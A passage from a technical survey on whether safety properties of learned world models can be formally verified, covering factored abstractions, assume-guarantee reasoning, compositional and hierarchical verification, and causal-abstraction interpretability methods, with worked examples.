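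Information about one object may also leak into another's slot. Each leak can add a parent, which multiplies the number of conditional distributions for that object by 100.

Even perfect slots would not make the dynamics sparse. SlotFormer predicts future slots with a transformer, whose attention layers give every slot some influence on every other, so each of ten objects would have all ten as parents. A slot also holds a vector of continuous numbers instead of one of 100 cells. If only four of these numbers mattered, say position and velocity in the plane, dividing each into ten intervals would raise the ten-object example from 10⁷ to 10¹³ distributions, even with only two neighbours per object.

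### World models written as programs

Dependencies are easier to see in a program. A rule such as "if the player is on a ladder and presses up, the player moves up" involves only the player, the ladder and the action. According to *PoE-World* (2025), earlier systems such as WorldCoder searched for one large program describing the entire environment, and they did not work well beyond simple grid worlds.

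PoE-World combines many small programs instead. Each assigns probabilities to what happens next, and the model multiplies these and rescales the products to sum to 1. For example, if two equally weighted programs assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 to a fall, the products are 0.72 for falling and 0.02 for not falling, which rescale to 97% and 3%. Models built from a brief demonstration supported planning in complex Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*.

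Small programs seem a better starting point for a factored abstraction than slots, because a tool can identify which variables each rule uses. But the number of joint states is just as large, and PoE-World does not try to solve the computational problem of planning. Rescaling can also create correlations. If one program forbids two objects from occupying the same place, their next positions are no longer independent, and the structured abstraction would be unsound. A proof about the programs would also not cover errors in detecting objects on the screen.

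### What a proof about a learned factorisation would need

Suppose a world model has one latent variable for each of ten objects. A sound abstraction that relied on sparse dependencies would need limits on two errors. Let *η* be the most that variables other than an object's parents can change the probability of any event involving that object's next value. Let *κ* be the largest difference between the joint probability of any event at the next step and the probability computed as if the objects moved independently. Replacing the model with a factored one then changes the probability of an accident within *H* steps by at most

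*H*(*κ* + 10*η*).

If *κ* is zero and *η* is 10⁻⁵, the difference over 100 steps is at most 0.01, and an engineer could add this to the accident bound.

A designer can make both errors zero by giving each object's network only its parents as inputs and drawing the noise independently. The model then factors, but it will be inaccurate if real objects depend on more than the chosen parents. For a model trained without this restriction, *η* is a maximum over all states of the other objects, so sampling can only give a lower bound. A network verifier might give an upper bound, since the calculation involves a single pass through the network.

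The encoder also needs a proof, which again requires someone to specify which images are unsafe. None of the works described here proves these limits for a factorisation learned from images. The structured abstractions assume independent noise, and *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions* mentions detecting the dependency graph only as future research.

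## Can parts of a learned model be verified separately and the results combined?

If two carts run on separate tracks, a model checker can verify each one alone and search 82 states instead of 1,681. Factored abstractions save memory, but their solvers still visit every joint state. Compositional verification avoids this search. An engineer proves a property of each part, then shows that these properties together imply that the whole system is safe.

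Verifying parts separately is harder when they affect one another, because each proof then depends on an assumption about the other parts. Researchers have used this approach on networks of hundreds of similar subsystems with known equations, and on hand-written MDPs with up to a billion states. For an aircraft that steers by camera, it has produced exact requirements for the perception network, but no proof that the network meets them. None of the works described here applies it to a whole learned world model.

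### The assume-guarantee rule

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits the computer scientist Amir Pnueli with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component has an assumption about its environment and a guarantee that holds whenever the assumption does. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be two components, *P* the safety property and *A* an assumption about how *M*₂ behaves. The basic rule has two premises:

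1. *M*₁ satisfies *P* in every system where *A* holds.
2. *M*₂ satisfies *A*, whatever its surroundings do.

If both are true, the combined system satisfies *P*.

The rule saves work by checking *M*₁ against *A* instead of against *M*₂. If each component has a million states, the joint model can have 10¹². If *A* has 100 states, checking each premise means searching about 10⁸ states. The saving disappears if *A* has to be nearly as detailed as *M*₂. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed using the rule to separate a neural network from the rest of an autonomous system.

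### What an assumption about perception has to contain

Suppose a camera watches the ten-metre track, and a network estimates from each picture how far the cart is from the 5-metre mark. Once a second, the controller moves the cart back by half the estimated distance. The cart must always stay within 1 metre of the mark. If its true offset is *d* and the network reports *r*, the next offset is

*d*′ = *d* − *r*/2.

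Here *M*₁ is the controller and the cart, and *M*₂ is the camera and the network. For any *d* between −1 and 1, the next offset stays in range exactly when

2*d* − 2 ≤ *r* ≤ 2*d* + 2.

This is the weakest assumption, meaning that it excludes only readings that would cause a violation. When the cart is at the mark, the reading can be wrong by 2 metres in either direction. When the cart is 1 metre to the right, the network can overstate the offset by 3 metres but understate it by only 1. An engineer might prefer the simpler assumption that every reading is within 1 metre of the truth, which is also sufficient but rejects some safe networks.

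Either version has to relate the reading to the true position and hold for every picture the camera could take from that position. The first premise now involves two numbers instead of pixels, but the second still involves every possible picture.

### When each part relies on the other

The second premise may fail if the network works only near the middle of the track, where its training pictures came from. Suppose an engineer can prove that readings are within 1 metre of the truth, but only while the cart is within 1 metre of the mark. The guarantees for the network and the cart then depend on each other.

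The circular rule allows this under a condition on timing. In the example, it requires three things:

- The cart starts within 1 metre of the mark.
- If the cart has stayed in range up to now, the current reading is accurate.
- If the cart has stayed in range and the readings have been accurate up to now, the cart is in range at the next step.

Both guarantees then hold forever by induction. The starting position makes the first reading accurate, which keeps the cart in range for the next picture, and so on.

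Without this order in time, the argument can prove something false. Suppose each of two modules instantly copies the other's output. Each outputs 0 as long as the other does, so a circular argument concludes that both always output 0, but both could output 1 instead. The induction also works only for safety properties, which, if they fail, fail at a definite step. Suppose each of two drones must eventually take off if the other eventually does. Both can stay on the ground forever without violating either condition.

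*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* develops its theory for a kind of Moore machine, whose output depends on its current state but not on its current input. This supplies the necessary delay. The paper leaves practical tools to future work. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) cites a 2018 method by Elkader, Grumberg, Păsăreanu and Shoham that automates circular reasoning for ordinary finite-state systems.

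### Computing the assumption automatically

One line of algebra gives the weakest assumption for the cart. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute the weakest assumption automatically for TaxiNet, the taxiing network that they elsewhere replaced with a table of its errors. Their *M*₁ consists of the controller and simple hand-written rules for the aircraft's motion, over a finite set of positions and headings.

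The algorithm initially allows the network to return any reading at any time. It then works backwards from the accidents and removes the readings that would lead to one. The resulting automaton, called the assumption, accepts only safe sequences of readings. With three positions and three headings, *M*₁ has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 positions, *M*₁ has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the computation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

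These sizes are for an assumption that mentions only the readings. A second version also mentions the aircraft's true state and yields requirements for individual images. For example, when the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and pointing right, three of the nine possible readings are safe. Two of the three are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left. An industry partner uses these requirements to help specify what the network has to do.

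Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They suggest instead checking the assumption while the aircraft is moving. A run-time monitor usually has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it must use the version of the assumption based only on readings, which is stricter than necessary.

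PRISM confirmed that the model with the monitor stays safe. But for both networks tested, the probability that some reading violates the assumption approaches 1 as the run gets longer. The guarantee therefore covers the time before the first alarm, and an engineer still needs a safe response to the alarm.

### Combining proofs with tests

A less strict approach accepts statistical evidence for the parts that nobody can prove correct. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a car that must brake to avoid hitting the car in front. Each component has a contract, made up of an assumption and a guarantee. The perception system must estimate the distance to within a given error, the controller must brake fully if the estimate is below a threshold, and full braking must reduce the speed by a given amount. The proof assistant Lean can then check an argument that these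 contracts together prevent a collision.

The perception system takes the median of three sensors' readings. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate whatever the camera reports. Testing is needed only for conditions where at least one of the two guarantees does not apply.

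As in the cart's trials, 688 runs without a failure show with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If a proof covers 80% of driving conditions and all 688 runs come from the other 20%, the overall failure rate is below 0.2% with the same confidence. Vin and colleagues likewise report stronger guarantees for both the braking system and a drone than testing the whole system gave with the same amount of computation. Their guarantees cover runs of finite length and depend on the simulator and the manufacturers' specifications.

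Separate tests also save work when engineers retrain the camera network. They need to repeat only the tests that involve that network, whereas they would have to redo a test of the whole car from the start.

Combining probabilities requires care because sensor failures can share a cause, such as fog. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) prohibits composing contracts whose random inputs overlap, so that related inputs are not treated as independent.

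Contracts can also connect a complicated stochastic system to a simpler one. Schön, Haesaert and Soudjani (2025), in *Formal Control for Uncertain Systems via Contract-Based Probabilistic Surrogates*, observe that accurate models are often too complex for formal methods, so they work with a surrogate model. A probabilistic simulation relation limits how far the system can depart from the surrogate, and with what probability. A controller that is correct for the surrogate then has a somewhat weaker guarantee on the real system. They claim a significant gain in scalability.

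### Networks of weakly coupled subsystems

Compositional methods in control theory have handled much larger systems by abstracting many similar subsystems one at a time. The main difficulty is that an error in one subsystem's abstraction affects its neighbours, whose errors then affect it.

Suppose rooms form a ring, and each room's temperature has its own finite abstraction. At every step, a room's error is at most half its previous error, plus *b* times the error of each of its two neighbours, plus 0.01 degrees from new rounding. If every room starts with no error, the errors never exceed

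0.01 / (0.5 − 2*b*).

The limit is 0.1 degrees for *b* = 0.2 and 0.5 degrees for *b* = 0.24. At *b* = 0.25 there is no limit, because errors come back around the ring as fast as they fade. The formula doesn't include the number of rooms, but if each of 200 rooms affected all the others, *b* would have to be below about 0.0025.

This is an example of a small-gain condition. In the general form described by Samari and colleagues, an engineer collects the gains in a matrix and checks that its spectral radius is less than one. The spectral radius is the factor by which errors eventually grow or shrink with each multiplication by the matrix. If it is less than one, results for the separate subsystems carry over to the whole network.

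Small-gain conditions depend only on the size of each influence, so they can reject a network in which influences cancel out. Suppose d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *cy* and d*y*/d*t* = −*y* − *cx*. A small-gain argument requires *c* to be less than 1. But the two terms containing *c* cancel in the derivative of *x*² + *y*², so this sum shrinks at the same rate for every *c*. Dissipativity conditions also depend on the direction of influences. According to Samari and colleagues, these conditions combine the connections between subsystems with a description of each subsystem's exchanges in one matrix, which must be negative semidefinite.

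*From Dissipativity Theory to Compositional Construction of Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2017) uses such conditions to bound, in probability, the error between a stochastic network and a network of finite MDPs. The main example is a circular building with 200 rooms, where each room has one temperature and heat flows only between adjacent rooms. At ten cells per room, the separate abstractions need 2,000 cells in total, while a joint grid would need 10²⁰⁰. *Compositional Abstraction of Large-Scale Stochastic Systems* (2019) relaxes the conditions by comparing the system and its abstraction every few steps instead of at each step, so not every subsystem has to be stabilisable on its own.

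Later methods work from data and set no upper limit on the number of subsystems. Samari and colleagues describe two such methods, which construct barrier certificates with deterministic guarantees for these "infinite" networks. Without composition, sum-of-squares optimisation, a widely used way of constructing certificates, can rarely handle more than ten state variables.

The savings depend on the property being verified as well as the coupling. If every room has to stay between 19 and 21 degrees, an engineer can check each room separately, treating its neighbours' temperatures as a bounded disturbance. A limit on the building's total power use, however, concerns all the rooms at once. The network of finite MDPs still has 10²⁰⁰ joint states, too many to check directly, so someone would have to divide the limit among the rooms.

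### Neural certificates for 100 vehicles

Zhang, Xiu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems*, train the controllers and certificates of such a network as neural networks. In one example, each truck in a convoy should keep an equal distance from the trucks in front and behind. Each truck has a function *V*ᵢ that measures how far it is from this goal. Whenever *V*ᵢ is at least as large as a slightly reduced version of each neighbour's value, it has to fall:

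if *V*ᵢ ≥ *χ*(*V*ⱼ) for every neighbour *j*, then d*V*ᵢ/d*t* ≤ −*αV*ᵢ,

where *α* is positive and *χ*(*v*) is always less than *v*. The truck with the largest value in the convoy always meets the "if" part, so the largest value keeps falling and all the trucks approach the goal.

The condition for one truck involves only that truck and its two neighbours. Certificates valid for five identical trucks are therefore valid for a convoy of any length. Zhang and colleagues trained on 5 trucks (15 variables) and used the result without further training on 100 trucks (300 variables). They also trained on 4 drones and used the result on 100. Of the three decentralised controllers they tested on the large systems, theirs had the smallest tracking errors.

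However, these are experimental results, not proofs. Training checks the condition only on sampled states, and Zhang and colleagues call the resulting functions candidates. The method also requires the equations of motion. Proving the condition for the convoy would at least be a small problem, since the condition involves at most nine variables however many trucks there are.

### Joining MDPs end to end

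The subsystems of a building or a convoy all run at the same time, but a robot that patrols one room after another is in only one component at a time, which makes it much easier to verify. *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) describes sequential systems like this as string diagrams, in which wires connect the exits of one MDP to the entrances of another.

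Suppose the robot gets from room A to room B with probability 0.9 and breaks down otherwise. From B, it finishes with probability 0.8 and returns to A with probability 0.2. Its chance of finishing is

0.9 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.88.

The calculation uses only the probabilities of getting from each entrance to each exit, so the number of positions inside a room doesn't matter. The tool also records the expected reward for each entrance and exit pair. For each room, it keeps every strategy that no other strategy beats on both reward and the chance of leaving by the right exit, because a strategy with a higher reward inside the room may be more likely to leave by the wrong exit. The number of strategies it keeps tends to grow with the number of available actions.

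The tool solved models with 10⁸ to 10⁹ positions in 6 to 130 seconds on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Much of the speed comes from solving identical components only once. When the researchers made some identical components look different, so that the tool had to solve twice as many, the time for one model doubled from 21 to 42 seconds.

The table shows how the time depends on how finely the tool divides the model. In the intermediate setting, PRISM solves the smaller components whole and the tool combines the results. The time limit was 20 minutes.

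| Model | Positions | Divided completely | Intermediate | PRISM on the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet transmission | 250,000 | timeout | 1 s | 65 s |
| Patrol | 10⁸ | 22 s | 22 s | timeout |
| Wholesale | 5 × 10⁷ | timeout | 14 s | timeout |

*Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) extends the approach from expected rewards to requirements that something happens infinitely often with probability 1. Neither paper covers components that run in parallel. Watanabe and colleagues believe handling them would require storing far more than entrance and exit probabilities. They point instead to an earlier assume-guarantee framework by Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and Qu, which can't always find the contracts it needs automatically. A learned world model that predicts many objects at once is a parallel system, so the billion-state results don't transfer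 to it.

### Where to cut a learned world model

A world model usually has a separate encoder, dynamics network and decoder or reward predictor, but training often adjusts them together, and the latent vector passed between them has no fixed meaning. An assumption about the cart can refer to its position, but nobody knows what an assumption about the seventeenth latent component would imply about the track. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that contracts are insufficient if the interface between components doesn't preserve the meaning the contracts depend on.

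Engineers can create a meaningful boundary between the networks by training the perception network to output positions, as TaxiNet does. This may discard information that end-to-end training would have used. Alternatively, they can keep the latent vector and prove that the encoder maps every picture of a cart positioned between 2 and 3 metres into a certain box of latent vectors. The dynamics network then needs a guarantee only for that box, but the proof about the encoder again requires someone to define the set of pictures.

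Another objection is that an assumption strong enough to make the proof work may be false. This matters most when the assumption is stronger than the proof needs. If even the weakest assumption that would suffice is false, the combined model has an unsafe run. The violation shows which readings cause it, and the engineer can use them to retrain the network or change the controller.

Errors at the interfaces also add up. If a learned dynamics model predicts the cart's motion to within 0.1 metres, the perception error that the proof can tolerate falls from 1 metre to 0.8. If the dynamics error is 0.5 metres, the tolerance is zero. These errors do not grow over time because the controller halves the cart's offset at each step, but they might grow in a learned model of a system without such a controller.

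Finally, each part has to be small enough to verify. One abstraction may serve for 100 identical drones, but it would still have the 10¹² cells of a single drone's grid, before adding variables for the influence of neighbouring drones. Samari and colleagues note the same limit for many of the data-driven methods, which need exponentially more samples as each subsystem grows. Traffic networks have unknown and changing connections, and Samari and colleagues list networks of this kind as an open problem.

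TaxiNet is the closest of these examples to a learned world model, but its dynamics are a few hand-written rules. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents verifiable world models as a goal for future research. It cites early work that turns learned representations into symbols for compositional synthesis, which automatically builds a controller from separately solved parts.

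## Do hierarchy and longer time steps make safety verification tractable?

A robot crossing a large building may take a thousand small steps but choose a door only twenty times. An option is a sub-policy that runs for many time steps and that a planner treats as one action, such as "go from the west door to the north door". Watanabe and colleagues joined hand-written MDPs end to end in this way, and options extend the idea to policies learned by a neural network.

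Verification then has two levels. For each option, an engineer finds a lower bound on the probability of safely reaching its exit from any point in its starting region. The options become the edges of a small graph, and a model checker computes the probability of reaching the goal in that graph. The size of the graph depends on the number of doors, not the number of positions inside the rooms.

Hierarchy and longer time steps make long tasks easier to verify, but they do not reduce the number of variables within a region. Strict bounds exist for hierarchies with known dynamics. For learned policies in unknown environments, the success probabilities either are estimated from test runs or have error bounds too loose to use.

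### Fewer chances to fail

The probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' failure probabilities. For 1,000 steps that each fail with probability 0.001, that sum is 1, so the bound is uninformative. For 20 options that each fail with probability 0.01, it is 0.2, so the whole trip succeeds at least 80% of the time.

To get an error of 0.01 per option, the engineer has to analyse the option as a whole, for example by showing that its controller corrects small deviations before the robot reaches the door. If each option takes 50 steps and the engineer instead adds up the step errors inside it, the option's error is 0.05 and the total for 20 options is 1 again.

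Testing each option separately can also take more runs than testing the whole trip. Showing with 99.9% confidence that one option fails less than 1% of the time takes 688 runs without a failure, so testing 20 options takes 13,760 runs. Showing with the same confidence that the whole trip fails less than 20% of the time takes only 31 successful runs. The separate tests are worth the extra runs when the engineer reuses the options for many trips.

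### Safety between the doors

A robot can start and end an option in safe states and still pass through a fire on the way. A safety property therefore has to hold at every step inside the option, and a run that enters an unsafe state must count as a failure even if the robot later reaches its goal. Researchers call reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state a reach-avoid objective.

The same problem affects models that predict further ahead. If predictions are one second apart, a cart with a top speed of 2 metres per second can stray up to 1 metre from the nearest predicted position. If they are ten seconds apart, it can stray up to 10 metres, the length of the track. Without information about the motion between predictions, the safety margin has to grow with the time step.

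### Trained options with measured success rates

Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, tested the two-level scheme in a labyrinth with pools of lava. A robot must have at least a 0.95 probability of reaching the goal without touching lava. It can be in 1,600 combinations of position and orientation, and each action has a 10% chance of being replaced by a different one. The researchers specified 12 options in advance, each with a starting region, an exit region and a time limit, and trained a separate network for each option they needed.

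If one option's exit region overlaps another's starting region, the exit region must lie entirely inside the starting region. The same options are then available from every state in the exit region, so the planner can treat the region as one state. Neary and colleagues prove that if every option achieves its stated success probability from every state in its starting region, the probability computed in the graph is a lower bound on the real system's probability.

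An optimiser calculates the success rate each option needs for the whole task to succeed with probability 0.95. It first selected the shortest route, which has four options and passes through the lava rooms. One option needed a success rate of 97% but reached only 88% after its full training budget. The optimiser then switched to a detour with five options at 99% each, which is just enough because 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. Training took fewer than 2 million steps, compared with about 30 million for a single network trained on the whole task. Neary and colleagues note that this comparison is unfair because the single network was not given the decomposition.

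The system made the same switch when the robot saw only 140-by-140-pixel colour images of its surroundings. It also did so in a physics simulator, where it had to roll a ball whose position and velocity make up four continuous variables. But in the image version, the regions are still sets of simulator states. The researchers assume that some outside mechanism stops each option when the robot reaches its exit.

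The theorem is proven, but the success rates used in it are estimated from 300 runs with randomly chosen starting states. These runs estimate the average success rate, while the theorem requires the rate from the worst starting state. If a policy always fails from one of a region's ten states and always succeeds from the others, its average success rate is 90% but its worst-case rate is zero. Even if all 300 runs succeeded, we could conclude with 99% confidence only that an option fails less than 1.5% of the time on average. Five such options in a row could fail about 7% of the time, more than the 5% that the specification allows.

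### Strict bounds for hand-written hierarchies

If every region has an explicit model, a tool can compute the bounds instead of estimating them. Junges and Spaan (2022), in *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models*, replace each region with one state of a "macro-MDP". That state records the expected reward for crossing the region and the probability of each exit. Their tool uses intervals instead of exact values for regions it hasn't solved, and refines the intervals that affect the answer most.

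In their small example, a sender passes a token over an unreliable channel three times. The token and an acknowledgement must each get through, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, so one transfer takes 2/*p* time units on average. If *p* can range from 0.32 to about 0.78, the average is between 2.56 and 6.25 units for one transfer and between 7.68 and 18.75 for all three. Splitting the possible values of *p* into two groups narrows the range for all three to 10.12–14.25 units. The exact total is about 12.3.

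Junges and Spaan tested models with roughly 10⁷ to 10⁹ states under an 8-gigabyte memory limit, which they estimate can hold about 10⁸ states without the hierarchy. One model had about a billion states in 173,857 regions. Solving every region separately took 552 seconds, while refining the bounds to within 10% of each other took 21 seconds, and to within 5% took 48. Refinement was slower for one network model with 9,801 regions, where getting the bounds within 10% took 33 seconds and solving every region took 23.

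These bounds are deterministic and tighten to the exact value, but they require the best way to cross a region to also be the best choice for the whole task. This holds if the region has only one exit or offers no choices, but it can fail if, for example, the fastest way across a room drains the battery that the robot needs later. Watanabe and colleagues avoid this restriction by keeping several strategies per room, which takes more computation.

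The second restriction is that each region has a single entry state. A room with four doors therefore needs four copies in the model. If an obstacle could be in any of 400 cells when the robot enters, the room needs 1,600 copies.

### Learning the rooms as well

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) assumes less. The engineer supplies a map of which rooms connect, but the dynamics inside a room can be unknown as long as a simulator exists. For each room and exit, reinforcement learning trains a policy together with a latent MDP of the kind Delgrange had earlier extracted from control tasks. The planner then solves an MDP whose size is proportional to that of the map.

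The planner must remember which door the robot came through, because a policy might reach the north door safely from the west but hit an obstacle if it starts from the east. The states of the planner's MDP are therefore connections between rooms rather than rooms. Delgrange and colleagues prove that this much memory is enough for an optimal planner with the given policies.

They tested the method in a grid world and in a visual environment based on the video game *Doom*, both with moving obstacles. They report a high probability of success and predictions close to the observed values, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm had difficulty finding a policy. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version, gives less favourable results for grid worlds made of rooms with 20 by 20 cells.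 The robot loses a life when it meets an obstacle or runs out of time. The last two columns discount a success by 1% for every step it takes.

| Rooms | Lives | Obstacles | Observed success | Predicted, discounted | Observed, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
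| 7 × 7 | 7 | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

The same four policies, one for each direction, were used on all of these maps, whereas separate policies for every room and direction would number 36 even on the smallest map. But the predicted values are between about 2 and 760 times the observed ones, and the success rate is close to zero on the largest map.

The formal guarantee is "probably approximately correct": with a stated confidence, the difference between the predicted and true values stays below a calculated limit. In the 2024 version, that limit is

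(*L*_I + *κL*_P / *ξ*) / (*r*(1 − *γ*)),

where *L*_I is the error in modelling how the robot enters rooms, *L*_P is the average transition error inside rooms, *γ* is the discount factor and *r* is how often an episode restarts. *ξ* is the smallest probability that a run continues inside a room instead of leaving or restarting. The upper estimates of the transition error range from 0.48 to 0.78. With *γ* = 0.99, they put the limit at 48 or more even if every other factor is as favourable as possible. As with the earlier latent MDPs, a limit above 1 says nothing about these runs.

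The remaining factor, *κ*, accounts for a shift in the entry states. During training, each room starts with the robot at a random entrance and the obstacles in arbitrary positions. In the full building, obstacles move between rooms, and the options used earlier determine when and how the robot arrives. Suppose a policy fails exactly when an obstacle is beside the door, which happens in 1% of training runs. If the previous option draws an obstacle there half the time, the failure rate rises from 1% to 50%.

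Delgrange and colleagues require training to start from every entry state that occurs in the building. They bound *κ* by the largest ratio between any state's entry probabilities in training and in the building, raised to the power of the number of states. A ratio of 1.1 with only 400 states, one for each cell of a single room, gives about 4 × 10¹⁶. The theorem shows that small enough errors inside the rooms keep the error for the whole building small, but the formula is far too pessimistic to certify a building.

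They contrast their approach with CLAPS, another two-level method, in which each option comes with a certificate function that bounds its chance of reaching the goal without an accident. CLAPS doesn't need a latent model, but it requires known transition probabilities.

### When skills determine the states

All these methods require someone to supply a decomposition. A robot could instead derive its high-level states from what its skills can do. Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, builds on his earlier result with Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez that an agent's skills determine the abstract representation it needs, and that adding a skill requires a new representation. Alternating between learning skills and building representations produces a hierarchy.

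To support a sound plan, the symbols must describe the states from which each skill can run and the states in which it can end. A sequence of skills is guaranteed to be executable if every state in which one skill can end is a state from which the next can run. Neary and colleagues' rule for exit regions enforces the same condition by design.

The number of symbols stays small if skills meet the subgoal condition, meaning that a skill's end states don't depend on where it started. For a cart, "drive to the 5-metre mark" meets the condition because the cart always ends near the mark, so one symbol is enough. The end point of "drive 2 metres to the right" depends on the starting point, so the planner may need a new symbol after every use. In a weaker form of the condition, a skill sets some variables to fixed values and leaves the others unchanged, as when a robot picks up a cup without moving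 its base.

Learned skills often don't meet this condition exactly, and *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) argues against relying on it. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) learns both the symbols and the skills from raw demonstrations, so it needs no hand-made decomposition. But each learned symbol needs its own proof. If the symbol for "at the door" also covers a position from which the next skill fails, a plan can be correct in the symbolic model and fail in reality. The two sets also leave out the states the robot passes through during a skill, so safety during the skill needs a separate check.

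### World models with several time scales

Recent world models learn their own hierarchies, mainly to plan further ahead. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a coarse and a fine model in the same latent space. The coarse model plans in long steps towards the goal, and its first predicted state becomes the fine model's target. This improved long-horizon planning with three kinds of world model. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) gives the coarse model a separate latent space and learns a map from the fine model's predictions into that space.

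In *H-JEPA* (2026), every level has its own latent space and predicts further ahead than the level below. When a simulated four-legged robot navigated a maze from images, using three levels raised its success rate from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation needed for planning. Part of such a gain may come from easier search rather than better prediction. *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites evidence that a planner with a limited budget can fail even when its world model is strong.

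These gains are experimental success rates and do not guarantee safety. To use such a hierarchy in the two-level scheme, an engineer would have to prove that the fine controller gets within a known distance of each latent target, that the next stage works from anywhere within that distance, and that the system stays safe along the way.

Longer time steps also don't remove the system's instability. If differences between nearby states grow by 2% per step, an accurate coarse model that covers 500 steps in 20 jumps of 25 must increase these differences by 64% per jump, so the total growth is the same. The jumps avoid only the extra error that a verifier would have added at the steps in between.

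### Where regions meet

Splitting a system's state space into regions does not stop the total number of grid cells from growing exponentially with the number of variables. Halving the range of each of a drone's twelve variables gives a region with 4,096 times fewer grid cells, but covering the original space takes 4,096 such regions. Hierarchy helps if the drone needs to visit only a few of these regions, or if many are similar enough to share one proof.

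The borders between options are also harder to handle for a drone than in a labyrinth. A doorway in a grid world may be a single cell, but a drone can pass through a real doorway at many speeds and angles, and the next option has to work for all of them. CORA's quadrotor proof holds only if the drone starts with all its angles and rotation rates at exactly zero. A drone arriving from another manoeuvre would almost never meet that condition, so the proof could cover only the first option in a sequence.

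## Can interpretability supply high-level states that can be verified?

The two-level schemes need high-level states, such as doors, rooms or symbols, which someone usually has to supply. A trained world model may already contain suitable states. If a network predicts a cart's motion well, some pattern in its activations probably encodes the cart's position. An engineer who found that pattern could build an abstraction from it instead of dividing thousands of latent coordinates into cells. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, look for such patterns.

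Researchers have found simple high-level variables in a language model with 7 billion parameters. But they only measured how often the network and a simple algorithm agree on sampled inputs, which is not a proof. Existing interpretability proofs cover much smaller networks and bound average accuracy rather than the chance of an accident.

### Swapping part of one run into another

A causal abstraction maps a network to a simpler causal model, such as an algorithm, so that interventions on the two have matching effects. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave an influential definition in 2019, and interpretability researchers later adapted it to neural networks.

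The usual test is an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces part of its internal state with the values from a run on another input, the source. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "*x*₁ and *x*₂", where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its two hidden neurons rotate the input by 20 degrees:

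*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂.

The network answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs.

The candidate algorithm stores *x*₁ in one variable and *x*₂ in another, then combines them. Suppose *h*₁ corresponds to the first variable. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the algorithm's first variable with its source value gives "true and true", so the answer changes to "true". The same replacement in the network sets *h*₁ to its source value, 0.60, and leaves *h*₂ at its base value, 0.94. They add up to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The network computes the right function, but its neurons don't match the algorithm's variables.

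Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates equal to *x*₁ and *x*₂. If the researcher swaps the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true", as the algorithm predicts. The answer matches the algorithm's prediction for all 16 combinations of base and source.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It is 100% for the rotated coordinate. For *h*₁ it is still 94%, because the swap described above is the only one of the 16 that fails. So a high IIA doesn't rule out a wrong mapping.

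### Searching for the right rotation

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds one by gradient descent. The researcher proposes an algorithm and chooses a layer. With the network's weights fixed, the search adjusts a rotation until swapping the rotated coordinates changes the output as the algorithm predicts. In one test, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, either both equal or both unequal. The search found one yes-or-no variable per pair, with an IIA of 100%.

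Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended the search to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, in *Interpretability at Scale*. Alpaca had to say "yes" only if a price lay between two given amounts, and it was right 85% of the time. The table shows the best IIA for four algorithms that would each solve the task, with the approximate result of a random rotation for comparison.

| Algorithm | Variables tested | Best IIA | Random rotation |
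|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lower limit first | "above the lower limit" | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Check both limits | "above the lower limit", "below the upper limit" | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Measure the distance from the midpoint | midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Treat the range as one object | the range | 0.72 | 0.60 |

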